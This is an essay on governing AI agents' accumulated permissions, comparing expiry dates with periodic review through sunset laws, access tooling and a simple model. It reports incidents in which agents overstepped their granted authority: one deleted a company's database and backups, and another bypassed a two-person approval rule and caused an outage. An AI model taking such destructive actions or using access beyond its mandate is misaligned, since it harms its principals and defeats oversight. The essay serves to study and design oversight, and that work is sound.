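# Expiry dates on authority given to AI, compared with periodic review

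## How small grants of authority to AI add up

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending emails, running code or paying bills, as well as answering questions. It needs permission to take these actions, and people tend to grant permissions one at a time, as the agent proves useful. The permissions then stay in force, so after a year or two an agent can hold much more authority than its owner would have agreed to on the first day, even though the owner approved each permission.

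One proposed remedy is to put an expiry date on every permission, so that it ends unless someone renews it. Legislatures do this to some laws with sunset clauses, and computer security teams do it with just-in-time access and expiring tokens. The more familiar remedy is periodic review, in which someone goes through the permissions every quarter or year and withdraws those that no longer make sense. With a diligent owner, the two would have much the same result. But if the owner is busy and does nothing, permissions with an expiry date end, while those subject only to review stay in force.

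### A small firm over one year

A hypothetical firm of six people sells bicycle parts online. In January the owner lets an AI assistant draft replies to customers' emails, and an employee checks each draft and sends it. By April the employee is correcting perhaps one draft in fifty, so the owner lets the assistant send routine replies itself. In July she notices that many of the emails her staff still handle are requests for small refunds, which the firm nearly always pays, so she lets the assistant issue refunds under 50 dollars. In October a brake cable supplier misses two deliveries. The assistant finds a better supplier within the hour, and the owner tells it to choose the suppliers of small parts from then on.

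Each of these steps is hard to fault, because it was small and the owner had a record of good work to go on. But she never asked herself whether she wanted a system that talks to her customers, pays out her money and decides whom she buys from, because none of her four decisions raised that question.

Real businesses are taking steps like these. Entrepreneur's *Small Business Owners Are Now Overseeing Entire Teams of AI Agents*, which retells a New York Times report, describes a bankruptcy lawyer, Scott Bell, who began by using AI tools as assistants. He gave agents client intake and routine inquiries, then let them judge how urgent emails were and prepare case summaries. Sometimes they questioned clients without his immediate involvement. The supplier step is realistic too, since Ramp, which sells purchasing software, has launched agents that find vendors and review contract terms and is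 marketing them partly to smaller companies, according to PYMNTS's *Ramp Launches AI Agents to Automate Corporate Procurement* (2026).

The firm's owner is the *principal*, the person or body that gives authority to an AI system and can take it back. Elsewhere the principal might be a company board or a government agency. A *grant* is permission to decide or do a certain kind of thing, such as issuing refunds under 50 dollars. The owner's four grants are all *standing grants*, because they continue until someone ends them. *Accumulated delegation* is the sum of all the grants in force, each of which was minor when the owner made it.

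The owner's decision that the assistant may pay small refunds is a *mandate*. The token or certificate that the assistant's software presents to the payment company for access is a *credential*. The mandate stops at 50 dollars, while the credential may well give access to the whole account. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the damage such a gap can cause. A coding agent doing a routine task for a company called PocketOS used an access token that had been issued for managing internet domains but could also destroy live data. In about nine seconds, the agent deleted the company's main database and every volume-level backup. A mandate can also outlast its credentials. A credential may expire every night and be replaced automatically, while the mandate behind it continues for years without anyone looking at it.

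Suppose the owner had written in July that the refund grant would end on 31 December. This is an *expiry*, a rule that the grant ends on a set date, or at a set event, unless someone renews it. If she does nothing by the end of December, the grant *lapses* and refund requests go back to an employee. If she extends it, that is a *renewal*. She may examine six months of refunds carefully before renewing. In an *unexamined renewal*, she clicks "extend" out of habit, or software extends the grant automatically, and nobody judges whether the firm still wants it. Under *periodic review*, she would go through the grants each December, and any grant she did not end would continue.

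### Why standing grants pile up

The benefit of a grant is immediate. On the day the assistant took over small refunds, an employee got back several hours a week. Ending the grant would take effort, because someone would have to take the work back, relearn the refund rules and live with slower replies. In return, the firm would avoid a mistake that might never have happened, which is hard to notice or budget for. A stream of refund emails prompted one grant and a missed delivery prompted another, but no ordinary event in the firm's year prompts anyone to ask whether the assistant should still be doing these things. The most likely prompt is an accident, when it is too late to prevent the harm.

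People who manage access to computers have long called this pattern "privilege creep". *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) attributes it to permissions being easier to grant than to revoke, especially when people change jobs inside an organisation. The paper gives the example of an attacker who broke into Microsoft through an old test account. Over time, the account had gathered enough elevated privileges for the attacker to create new malicious applications.

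Much of this leftover authority goes unused. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which users and programs used only 1% of the permissions they held, and another finding that 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub had more privileges than they needed. The 1% figure comes from a single vendor and deserves some caution, but the accompanying explanation is convincing: excess authority persists because its holders never use most of it, so nobody is bothered by it.

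The bicycle firm's case is different because its assistant uses its grants every day. Those grants are hard to end because the work has moved to the assistant. An expiry date would remove unused permissions with little disruption, but it would force the firm to make a difficult choice about the ones in daily use.

An AI agent can build up unneeded authority even if it receives each permission only when it needs it. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines privilege creep for AI agents as a capability that stays within reach after the last step that justified it. In the paper's example, an agent must read a file, then change a setting, then send a message, and it receives each permission at the step that requires it. If nobody withdraws any permissions, the agent holds no surplus permission at the first step, one at the second and two at the third, for a total of three units of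 needless exposure. Over *n* such steps, where each needs one new permission and no old one, the total is *n*(*n* − 1)/2, so exposure grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. All of this exposure comes from failing to withdraw permissions that were necessary when the agent received them.

Builders of AI agents have so far done little work on withdrawing permissions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep memory and state from one task to the next, found that only 72 of the works dealt with authority at all. The field has ways to grant and check permissions, but almost none to revoke them while an agent is running or to let them expire. Agents that start afresh with each task avoid the problem by accident, because their permissions reset.

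Wang and colleagues sorted 695 publicly reported incidents with AI agents by type of failure. They classified 44 of them, about 6%, as what they call overextension of delegated authority, in which a grant stays available after its original conditions have changed and nobody has renewed, narrowed or revoked it. In one incident, Microsoft's Copilot assistant kept returning material from code repositories after their owners had made them private or deleted them, and keys, tokens and internal software from more than 20,000 repositories remained retrievable. In another, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug. This let it bypass a rule requiring two people to approve such changes, and it took a cloud service in mainland China offline for roughly 13 hours.

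These incidents only partly support expiry dates. An expiry date might well have cut off access to the Copilot material. It would probably not have prevented the Kiro incident, because the access was current and had passed to an agent that should never have had it. The 6% is a share of incidents in public databases, so it is weak evidence of how often authority grows too broad in firms where nothing has visibly gone wrong.

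There is better evidence on how the latitude itself grows. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on users of Claude Code, the company's own coding agent, which by default asks for approval before each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with around 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of its turns against 5% for newcomers. They seem to have still been paying attention, but stepping in when something looked wrong instead of checking beforehand. Part of the rise may also come from people adjusting a default that never suited them. The data cover one product, used mostly for software, and show that latitude grew with experience, but not that it grew past what users would endorse.

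People seem to think about individual grants of authority. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, found that they set their trust task by task. They gave the agent wide latitude for advice and low-stakes work, but required confirmation before anything irreversible or visible to outsiders. The bicycle firm's owner did much the same. People who judge task by task can miss how grants combine. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) points out that each permission in a chain may look harmless while the whole chain creates a risk that reviewing each permission separately would not catch.

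The firm's assistant reads complaints, pays refunds and chooses suppliers, and it may sensibly drop a supplier whose parts lead to many refunds. Anyone who sends enough false complaints can therefore influence whom the firm buys from. The owner never gave strangers a say in her purchasing, and she would not discover that they have one by examining the refund and supplier grants separately, since each is fine on its own.

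### The same process across a society

A bicycle shop can recover from all this in a bad month or two. But in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that humanity as a whole could lose influence over its economy, culture and governments through steps as voluntary as the shop owner's. They also published a version of the argument at the International Conference on Machine Learning that year.

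The argument starts from how people keep large institutions roughly in line with their interests. Some of the control is explicit, as when citizens vote and customers choose what to buy. Some is implicit, because institutions have needed human work and thought to function. A firm will find it difficult to cheat customers if its staff refuse to do it, for example. As AI replaces human labour and cognition, the implicit control weakens because the institution can carry on without the people who might have objected. The explicit controls weaken as well. Each replacement happens for local reasons, such as being cheaper or faster or because a competitor has already done it, so people can lose control without anyone seizing power.

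Alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers and users intend, may not prevent this even when it succeeds. The bicycle firm's assistant pays exactly the refunds the owner authorised and picks suppliers by her criteria, but she now knows her customers less well, and the employee who used to deal with suppliers has forgotten the prices. Her control shrinks as the assistant follows her instructions. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning each system is not enough, because human influence can decline while every system follows its assigned goals. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* likewise treats the danger as one that could remain even if researchers stop AI systems from seeking power or scheming.

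*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual accounts like this one for relying on social domains that they do not work out in enough detail. That seems fair, because the path from many firms saving labour to a civilisation losing its influence is mostly reasoning, with few measurements. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts accumulated delegation as one possible route to permanent disempowerment, but only if people have permanently lost any realistic means of regaining their influence. Temporary delegation does not meet that condition, and neither does dependence by itself.

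Expiry dates are attractive partly because, on paper, they keep every delegation temporary. But they do not reduce the competitive pressure to renew. An owner who lets the supplier grant lapse may lose business to a rival who renews theirs.

### The remedy, its rival and four claims

Under expiry by default, every grant of authority to an AI system ends on a set date unless the principal renews it. Under periodic review, the principal examines the grants on a schedule, and each one continues unless they end it.

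For expiry to hold down accumulated delegation, four claims have to be true, or true often enough:

1. Inaction is what keeps grants alive. If the owner still has the supplier grant in place because she never thought about it again, a date changes the outcome. If she has it in place because she likes it, she'll renew it in December and the date will have cost her ten minutes.

2. A deadline produces real judgement. Someone has to look at what the assistant has done and be willing to say no. An unexamined renewal leaves the authority where it was and adds a recent date to it, which may reassure people who ought to be asking questions.

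3. Judging grants separately controls the total. The owner approved four reasonable steps and got a sum she had never considered. Four reasonable renewals could give her the same sum again, false complaints and all.

4. The principal can afford a lapse. On 31 December somebody at the firm must still be able to choose a supplier of brake cables. If nobody can, the owner will renew whatever she thinks of the assistant's choices, and she becomes less able to refuse with each further piece of work that she hands over.

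## Sunset clauses, just-in-time access and expiring tokens

If the bicycle firm's refund grant had an end date, the owner would have to decide in December whether to renew it. An end date on the assistant's token would probably not require a decision from her, because software replaces tokens automatically. Since people call both of these "expiry", it helps to check what ends on the date in any scheme, who can renew it, and whether a person judges anything at the renewal.

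### Laws that end by themselves

Roman lawyers had a maxim for powers of this kind, *ad tempus concessa post tempus censetur denegata*, meaning that what someone allows for a period counts as refused once the period is over. In the Roman Republic, powers to collect special taxes or call up troops expired before the holder's term of office ended. Julius Caesar broke with the principle when he became dictator for life.

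The founders of the United States argued over the same device. The Constitution lets Congress fund an army for no more than two years at a time. According to Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007), Alexander Hamilton defended the limit because legislators would have to debate at least every two years whether to keep an army and vote in front of their constituents, and each vote would give the opposition a chance to raise the alarm. Gersen finds this plausible but far from proven. A temporary law may be easier to pass than a permanent one, and legislators may look at it less closely when it comes up for renewal.

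In the First Congress, some members saw no point in an end date for a new tax on imports, since a later Congress could repeal the tax. Elbridge Gerry answered that without an end date, the president or a single house could block the repeal. Repealing or renewing a law normally requires the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president, so any one of them can keep a permanent law in force, at least for a while, or let a temporary one expire. The tax act included an end date, as James Madison had wanted.

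Gerry's argument does not apply to the bicycle firm, where the owner can end any grant by herself. It matters more in a company where a department head, a security officer and a finance director must all agree before anyone withdraws an AI system's authority. An expiry date would let any one of them end the grant by declining to renew it.

These early American laws each carried their own date. Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* distinguishes a sunset clause, which ends all or part of one statute, from a general sunset law, which puts many agencies or programs on a schedule of review and renewal. The federal ban on certain assault weapons, passed by Congress in 1994, had a sunset clause with a ten-year limit, and it ended in 2004. Such a clause sets a deadline, but it doesn't by itself provide staff to study the law beforehand or a list of things to consider. Likewise,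 if the bicycle firm's refund grant expired in December, the owner would have a deadline but would have to find the evidence herself.

General sunset laws began in Colorado in 1976. According to LegiSource's *Sunset Review*, members of Common Cause, a citizens' group that campaigns for open government, drafted the Colorado law, and the state's regulatory department says that Colorado coined the term "sunset". The motive resembled the worry about accumulated delegation. In the law's 2021 text, *General Assembly Review of Regulatory Agencies and Functions*, the Colorado General Assembly declares that the state's own actions had multiplied agencies, programs and rules without enough oversight, though it doesn't call any particular agency a mistake.

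Colorado combined expiry with review from the start. The Colorado General Assembly's original act, *Concerning Regulatory Agencies, and Establishing a System for the Periodic Review* (1976), has a longer full title that also covers the termination, continuation or reestablishment of those agencies. Common Cause's *The Status of Sunset in the States* (1982) also defines sunset legislation as periodic review under the threat of automatic termination. This complicates the comparison between expiry and review, since the best-known form of expiry includes a review, and the date adds a penalty for doing nothing.

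Thirty-five other states followed Colorado within about six years, but many then lost interest, and by 1992 only 22 still used the process. The Council of State Governments' *Summary of Sunset Legislation*, which draws on a 2023 survey, shows that some states kept the reviews but dropped the expiry dates. One of them automatically ended agencies every six years until 1992. Its legislature must now pass a bill to end a specific agency. Wyoming's program evaluations grew out of its sunset process, but the state no longer schedules programs to end.

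Elsewhere there is still an expiry date, but renewal has become very easy. Under one scheme in the Council of State Governments survey, an agency must check its regulations against current law at least every seven years and file a letter saying whether it will amend them. A regulation expires if the agency neither files the letter nor reissues the regulation. The agency can therefore renew its own authority with a letter. That may work well for technical rules that nobody disputes, but it would be a strange way to control an agency that had outgrown its purpose.

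Colorado's sunset process has a weakness, because one renewal can turn a temporary advisory committee into a standing one. A regulatory agency there goes into a one-year wind-up unless a bill continues its regulation, as the Colorado General Assembly's *The Sunset Process* explains. An advisory committee starts with a maximum life of ten years, but after its first expiry date has passed, the responsible legislative committee may continue it indefinitely, according to the Colorado General Assembly.

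### The Texas procedure

Texas passed its sunset law in 1977 and still runs one of the most thorough versions. The state's Sunset Advisory Commission has twelve members, ten of them legislators, and had 134 bodies on its schedule as of September 2025, according to its *Sunset in Texas* (2025). Most of these bodies end on a date set in state law unless the legislature passes a bill to continue them.

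The Texas Workforce Commission, for example, has a sunset date in 2027. Before September 2025, the agency must send the Sunset Advisory Commission a report on how well it works and what problems it sees. It must also list every report that statute requires it to write and say whether anyone still needs each one.

The commission's staff then study the agency, typically for three to eight months. They interview its employees, look at how other states do the same work, and take confidential comments from the public. According to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *What does “Sunset” mean?*, they first ask whether Texas still needs the agency, whereas an audit would examine its spending or its compliance with the law. They assess how well the agency performs only if the answer is yes. They publish their recommendations, and the commission holds a public hearing where the agency can respond and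 anyone can testify. About a month later the commission votes on each recommendation, including whether to continue the agency.

The commission can only make recommendations, which its staff help to turn into a bill. The bill goes through the 2027 session like any other, so legislators can rewrite it and the governor can veto it. The Texas Legislature's *Texas Sunset Act* requires the commission to finish its review before 1 January of the year in which the agency would end, and to hold its hearings before 1 February. A bill can continue an agency for at most 12 years, after which the process starts again.

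If no bill passes, the agency may continue until 1 September of the following year to conclude its business, and it keeps its full powers until then unless another law provides otherwise. It must then stop, and its rules normally expire with it. Its property and records go to the state comptroller or to another agency. Its debts and contracts remain valid, and the governor names an agency to honour them. The governor can also name an agency to administer any laws it was responsible for. These provisions make a lapse much less disruptive. They also allow the agency's work to continue after the agency ends, as happened in 2025 when the Texas Lottery Commission lapsed and the state's licensing department took over the lottery.

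The bicycle firm could copy this quite easily. If the supplier grant lapsed on 31 December, the assistant might keep choosing suppliers until the end of March while an employee relearned the prices. The grant would still end, but nobody would have to take over buying parts on 1 January.

The Texas procedure relies heavily on human judgment, which takes a lot of work. The commission has about 30 staff and evaluates an average of 22 agencies every two years, or a little under three person-years per agency. A state can do that much work for a body that may run for another 12 years, but nobody could do it for every permission that an AI agent holds.

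The Sunset Advisory Commission must now also assess how an agency uses and oversees AI systems. So if a Texas agency lets an AI system sort licence applications, the commission should review that arrangement when it reviews the agency. But the sunset date applies to the agency, so the schedule would not prevent the AI system from taking on a new task every few months for 12 years.

Texas reviews some bodies without giving them an expiry date. River authorities, which manage water, get a limited review but cannot lapse, and neither can agencies created by the state constitution. The Sunset Advisory Commission has no expiry date either. Its authority is a standing grant, which continues unless the legislature passes a bill to abolish the commission.

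### Just-in-time access

An office needs someone who can reset passwords and open other people's mailboxes. The simple arrangement is to give an employee that power permanently, but then anyone who steals her login gets it too, at three in the morning as easily as at noon. Just-in-time access is meant to shorten the time in which the power is available. Microsoft sells a widely used version, Privileged Identity Management, and its documentation describes the following sequence:

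1. An administrator makes the employee *eligible* for a role, such as managing mailboxes. This alone doesn't let her open anything.
2. When she has a job that needs the role, she requests *activation* and chooses how long she wants it. The administrator sets the maximum, which can be anything from one hour to 24.
3. She may have to confirm her identity again, for example with her phone, and type in a justification. Some organisations also want the number of a support ticket.
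4. If the organisation requires approval, an approver accepts or refuses. After 24 hours without an answer, the request is dead and she has to submit a new one.
5. The role becomes active and she does the job.
6. When the time runs out, the system removes the role without anyone having to remember it.

An employee with a permanent role holds its powers for all 8,760 hours of the year. If she needs the role once a week and activates it for an hour each time, she holds them for 52 hours, or about 0.6% of the year. Even with eight-hour activations, the figure is under 5%. A thief who steals her login outside those hours would have to get through the activation steps to use the role, which may mean having her phone and persuading an approver.

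A user's eligibility to activate a role usually has no expiry date, even though each activation does. Microsoft lets administrators give eligibility an end date or make it permanent, in which case it lasts until someone removes it. Google Cloud's Privileged Access Manager is similar. An administrator creates an "entitlement", which sets out who may request which roles and for how long. The access ends on time, but the entitlement stays until someone deletes it. An employee who moved to sales two years ago may therefore have no current access to everyone's mail but still be able to regain it by filling in a form.

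The approver makes a real but narrow judgement. He sees that a colleague wants the mailbox role for two hours to fix a named problem, and he can check that the problem exists. Whether she should be eligible for the role at all is a separate question, which may not be his to decide. If the organisation hasn't turned on approval, nobody except the requester judges the request.

If the bicycle firm's assistant could use such a system, it might request refund access every working morning and lose it every evening, about 250 times a year. The owner could truthfully say that the assistant never held refund access for longer than a day, even though she had not reconsidered the grant since July.

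Programs fit awkwardly into a procedure built for employees. Microsoft has ruled out eligible assignments for applications in its Azure cloud service because they cannot perform the activation steps, according to its documentation. Unlike most applications, an AI agent can write a good justification. But justifications are useful when a person has to stop and think before writing one and may have to defend it to her manager later. An agent can produce large numbers of them quickly, so they should provide little reassurance.

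### Access tokens and refresh tokens

OAuth is the standard behind the screens on which an app asks for access to someone's calendar, files or mail. It allows a person to give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published the current main version, OAuth 2.0, in 2012.

Suppose the bicycle firm's owner wants an agent to read her mail. The mail company shows her a screen with the agent's name and the access it would have, and she clicks "Allow". The mail company's authorisation server, which handles permissions, then issues an *access token*, a string of characters that the agent's software presents every time it fetches mail. The token normally comes with a field called "expires_in", which gives the token's lifetime in seconds, so a value of 3,600 means one hour.

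A token's short life limits the damage from theft, since whoever steals a one-hour token can use it for an hour at most. A service can often check a token without contacting the server that issued it, which is fast but means that cancelling the token may not take effect immediately.

The owner would soon give up on the agent if she had to click "Allow" 24 times a day. So the server can also issue a *refresh token*, which lasts much longer. When the access token runs out, the agent's software sends the refresh token to the authorisation server and gets a new access token. An agent that reads mail around the clock does this every hour, or 8,760 times a year, though the owner agreed only once. At each renewal the server checks that the refresh token is genuine and that nobody has cancelled it.

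A refresh token is worth stealing because it lasts so long, and the usual defence is *rotation*. Every time the software uses a refresh token, the server issues a new one and cancels the old. If a thief copies the token, the thief and the real agent will sooner or later both try to use it, and the second to do so will be using a cancelled token. This reveals a problem but not which of them is the thief, so the server can cancel the newest refresh token as well, and the owner then has to consent again. The task force's 2025 security guidance recommends rotation as one of two defences for apps that cannot keep a secret of their own, such as those running on a user's phone.

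Refresh tokens often have their own expiry dates, but regular use can postpone them indefinitely. Microsoft's last 90 days by default for most kinds of app, and each use brings a new token with a new 90 days. Google cancels a refresh token that nobody has used for six months. Both rules end access that the owner has forgotten and the software no longer uses. Neither would end the mail agent's access, because the agent renews it every hour. The owner is more likely to return to the consent screen because of another Google rule, which cancels refresh tokens that give access to Gmail when she changes her password. She would then reconsider the agent's access because of the password change, which is unrelated to whether she still wants the agent to have it.

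Short-lived tokens also do little against fast mistakes. The PocketOS agent did its damage in about nine seconds, and a one-hour token lasts 400 times as long. The problem was what the token allowed. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) write in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that an agent may hold a valid token and still lack the delegated authority for a particular request. They argue that systems should check authority at the time of each action, because a token issued earlier for a broad purpose cannot establish whether a specific action is allowed.

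Short-lived tokens can be combined with a longer deadline by which a person must renew the authority. Since 2022, Britain's financial regulator has required apps that read people's bank accounts to get each customer to reconfirm consent every 90 days. The app's software may renew its tokens many times in between, but if the customer doesn't reconfirm, the app has to stop collecting the data even if its tokens are still valid. Customers can confirm without thinking, but they are at least asked to decide.

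### Web certificates

A web certificate is a credential that lets a browser check that it has reached the real site and not an impostor. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and browsers show a warning when one has expired. The maximum term has shrunk over time, from five years around 2012 to 398 days in 2020.

In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, in which certificate authorities and browser makers set common rules, adopted a schedule that cuts the maximum certificate lifetime further, to 200 days from 15 March 2026, 100 days from March 2027 and 47 days from March 2029. Certificate authorities will also have to confirm more often that the applicant controls the address. By 2029 they may rely on an earlier check for only ten days.

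A company with 500 certificates had to make about 460 renewals a year under the 398-day limit. Under the 47-day limit, it will have to make nearly 3,900. One employee with a spreadsheet could manage 460 renewals, but 3,900 more or less requires software. This is partly deliberate. When the non-profit certificate authority Let's Encrypt chose 90-day certificates in 2015, it said it wanted to limit the damage from stolen keys and wrongly issued certificates, and to encourage automation.

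For security this is a sensible trade, because software is better than people at renewing things on time and a thief gets less use out of a stolen key. But shorter terms also removed a small opportunity for a person to notice that a site was no longer needed. If a company built a website for a sales campaign three years ago and then forgot it, the renewal software can keep getting new certificates for as long as the address and the server exist. It only has to prove to the certificate authority that it controls the address, for instance by placing a file there. When certificates lasted a year or more and somebody renewed them by hand, a reminder or an invoice at least reached a person.

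Short expiry dates may fail to control delegation. If renewing takes human effort, shorter terms mean more work, and people will look for ways to automate it. If the bicycle firm's owner had set the refund authority she granted to expire every week, she would probably, and reasonably, have asked someone to make the software extend it. With a yearly expiry date, she would have fewer renewals to decide on and might make those decisions herself.

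### What ends and what continues

| | Sunset law | Just-in-time access | Token or web certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What expires | An agency, a law or a power | One activation of a role | The credential |
| Usual term | Several years; up to 12 in Texas | Hours | About an hour for many access tokens; up to 200 days for a certificate |
| Who renews it | The legislature, by passing a bill | The eligible person, sometimes with an approver | Software, in most cases |
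| What a person judges | Whether the state still needs the agency or law | Whether today's task justifies access | Usually nothing after the first consent or set-up |
| What continues after the date | Some functions, if another body takes them over | Usually the eligibility to ask again | The mandate, and often the means of getting a new credential |

An expiring credential limits how long a thief can use it, and how long misuse can continue if someone also stops the renewals. An expiring activation keeps a power switched off when nobody is using it. An end date on eligibility is closer to what the bicycle firm's owner needs, because someone has to extend it. But that person is often an IT administrator, who can see that the assistant uses its refund access every day and has no reason to refuse. The owner is the one who should decide whether the firm still wants an AI system to pay out its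 money, and only an expiry date on the mandate brings that decision back to her.

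## What differs between expiry and review when nobody acts

A grant's *default* is what happens to it on its expiry or review date if nobody makes a decision. If the bicycle firm's owner is busy packing Christmas orders in late December and never opens her list of grants, the assistant still pays refunds in January under periodic review but not under expiry.

Expiry and periodic review can have the same dates, examiner and evidence, so the only necessary difference is what happens when nobody acts. Gersen describes temporary and permanent laws in the same way. Formally, they differ only in whether they lapse or continue if the legislature does nothing. This default does not settle how long either will last, because legislatures often extend temporary laws and sometimes repeal permanent ones.

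### The setting for silence in Microsoft Entra

Microsoft Entra ID is software that companies use to manage who can log in to what. It includes access reviews, in which managers or other reviewers go through a list of people and approve or deny each person's continued access to a group or an application. The administrator who sets up a review decides how many days it stays open. According to Microsoft, the administrator can also choose among four options under the heading "If reviewers don't respond":

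- "No change" leaves the person's access as it was.
- "Remove access" ends it.
- "Approve access" approves it.
- "Take recommendations" applies the software's own recommendation, which may depend on whether the person has signed in recently.

An administrator can therefore make a periodic review work much like expiry by changing one menu option, while keeping the same reviewers and list. Microsoft warns that if the administrator picks "Remove access" or "Take recommendations" and also lets the software apply results automatically, everyone could lose access to the resource when the reviewers fail to respond. For example, if a company ignored an August review of its payroll system, nobody might be able to run the payroll in September.

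The software's initial settings favour continued access. In the version that programmers use, the setting that applies a default decision when a reviewer doesn't respond is off until someone turns it on, according to Microsoft's *accessReviewScheduleSettings resource type*. The setting that applies results automatically is also off, so an administrator has to apply them by hand. If a manager denies a colleague's access in March and the administrator hasn't applied the result by May, the colleague still has access. Reviewers can also answer "Don't know", and Microsoft explains that the person then keeps the access and the software logs the answer.

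### Who has to make the effort

The *burden of inertia* is the effort needed to get something other than the default. It falls on whoever wants to end a grant under review, and on whoever wants to keep it under expiry.

Gersen analyses this shift for laws by separating the effort of passing a law from the effort of maintaining it, which includes fighting off attempts to repeal or amend it. This extends Gerry's argument about blocked repeals. Blocking a repeal is almost certainly easier than passing a new law, so an end date moves the harder job from a law's opponents to its supporters.

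Temporary laws don't necessarily take more effort overall. Gersen expects them to take less effort to pass. He also expects them to take less effort to maintain shortly before they expire, because opponents can wait. Few people would fight to repeal a law in its second year if it was going to end in its third. Congress did repeal the Bankruptcy Act of 1800 after three of its five years, but such early repeals seem to be rare.

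An employee at the bicycle firm who thinks the assistant pays too many refunds might complain in October if the grant has no end date, but wait quietly if it ends in December. If the owner then renews it without asking her, the expiry date has made supervision worse. A long term has a different drawback. Gersen expects people to treat a law with a ten-year term much like a permanent one in its early years.

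Moving the burden onto the people who want to keep a grant also matters less when renewal is easy. Congress has to pass a bill to renew a law, while the owner may only have to click "extend".

Repeated renewals can also shift the burden of acting back to those who want the authority to end. *Unintended Legislative Inertia* (Eyal-Cohen, 2021) describes the traditional view that temporary laws counter inertia because legislators must choose to extend them. It argues that repeated extensions can create their own inertia, as happened with a temporary American tax credit for research that Congress eventually made permanent. The supplier grant could become permanent in the same way as the firm comes to rely on it.

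### A model of how many grants remain

The following model is this reference's own, and its numbers are illustrations, not measurements. A company makes *n* new grants to its AI systems each year, and every grant in force has one date a year, for either review or expiry. What happens on the date depends on three probabilities:

- *a* is the probability that someone examines the grant.
- *e* is the probability that the examiner, having looked, ends it.
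- *s* is the probability that a grant with an expiry date gets renewed even though nobody examined it, whether by habit or by software.

Under review, a grant ends only if someone examines it and decides against it, so the share of grants that end each year is *a* × *e*. Under expiry, a grant also ends if nobody examines or renews it, so the share is *a* × *e* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *s*).

This share is the removal rate. The number of grants in force rises while the company makes more new grants than it loses. It stops rising when it reaches *n* divided by the removal rate, because the company then loses grants as fast as it makes them.

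Suppose the company makes 20 new grants a year, examines 30% of its grants on their dates, and ends 20% of those it examines. Review then removes 0.3 × 0.2, or 6%, of the grants each year, and the number in force settles at 20 / 0.06, or about 333. The result under expiry depends on *s*:

| | Share removed each year | Grants in force in the long run | Share lost each year that an examiner would have kept |
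|---|---|---|---|
| Review | 6% | 333 | None |
| Expiry, *s* = 1 | 6% | 333 | None |
| Expiry, *s* = 0.9 | 13% | 154 | 5.6% |
| Expiry, *s* = 0.5 | 41% | 49 | 28% |

If the company renews every unexamined grant, expiry has the same result as review but takes more clicks. If one unexamined grant in ten lapses instead, the number of grants more than halves. The effect is this large because review removes only 6% of grants a year, and the lapses remove another 7%.

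But the effect appears slowly. A company that started with no grants would have about 89 after five years under review, and about 77 under expiry with *s* at 0.9. Its managers might reasonably conclude that the expiry dates had achieved very little. Under review, the company would take about 11 years to get halfway to 333.

### What the lapses cost

When a grant lapses because nobody looked at it, nobody has judged whether the company still needs it. The share of grants that the company loses each year although an examiner would have kept them is (1 − *a*)(1 − *s*)(1 − *e*). With *s* at 0.9, this is 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.8, or 5.6%. Once the total has settled at 154, the company loses 20 grants a year, and an examiner would have kept about nine of them. With *s* at 0.5, an examiner would have kept about 14 of the 20.

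Some of these losses would be trivial, but losing the supplier grant in the busiest week of the spring could be expensive. The company would probably notice and make the grant again. If it promptly restored every lapsed grant that an examiner would have kept, the total would settle at about 270 instead of 154 with *s* at 0.9, and at about 154 instead of 49 with *s* at 0.5. So a large part of the reduction in the table comes from losing grants that the company would have wanted to keep if it had looked at each one separately. Not all of those losses are mistakes, because an examiner who judges grants one at a time can approve each of them even if she would reject the total.

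The company could also review more of its grants. If it examined 65% of them each year instead of 30%, it would remove 13% of the total each year, and the total would settle at 154, the same as under expiry with *s* at 0.9, without any grants being lost by accident. This seems clearly better if the company can find the people to do it. But even if it examined every grant every year, the total would settle at 100, because its examiners keep four out of five.

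The benefit of expiry also depends on how good the original decisions were. If they were mostly right, expiry makes people spend effort just to keep things as they are, as Gersen points out about laws. He prefers temporary laws when uncertainty is high, because legislators will know more by the renewal date. In the model, worse original decisions mean a higher *e*, the share of grants an examiner would end. With *s* at 0.9, raising *e* from 20% to 60% reduces accidental losses from 5.6% to 2.8%.

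### Assumptions that could change the result

The model is based on the assumption that unexamined grants are similar to examined ones. They may well be worse. People forget about grants they no longer use, and nobody misses those grants when they lapse. People are also more likely to renew the grants they rely on, even without examining them, so mostly the other grants would lapse. Both tendencies would make expiry less harmful than the table indicates. But a company may also neglect a grant because it works well and has never caused trouble, and then an accidental lapse does more harm.

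The model also assumes that the company makes the same number of new grants under both systems. Under expiry, the owner might agree to more of them because she knows that each will end in December, just as legislators may find a temporary law easier to pass. In an experiment by Underhill and Ayres (2022), sunset clauses did not raise participants' support for proposed laws overall, though they did raise it for conservative laws. With *s* at 0.9, the company would have to make about 43 new grants a year under expiry, instead of 20, to end up with as many as under review. It would be well below 43 at first, but might not stay there if AI systems keep taking on new kinds of work.

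A further assumption is that *s* stays the same from year to year. If people get used to renewing grants, or come to depend on them, *s* rises and the number of grants moves back towards 333. Legislatures and individuals provide some evidence on how high *s* can get.

### Whether a deadline makes people look

The table uses the same value of *a* for review and expiry, which may put expiry at a disadvantage. If the owner skips a review, nothing happens and she can do it next week, but if she ignores an expiry date, she may have customers waiting for refunds on 1 January. McMurtry (2002), in *Federal Sunset Proposals*, calls this part of a sunset measure "an action-forcing mechanism, carrying the ultimate threat of elimination".

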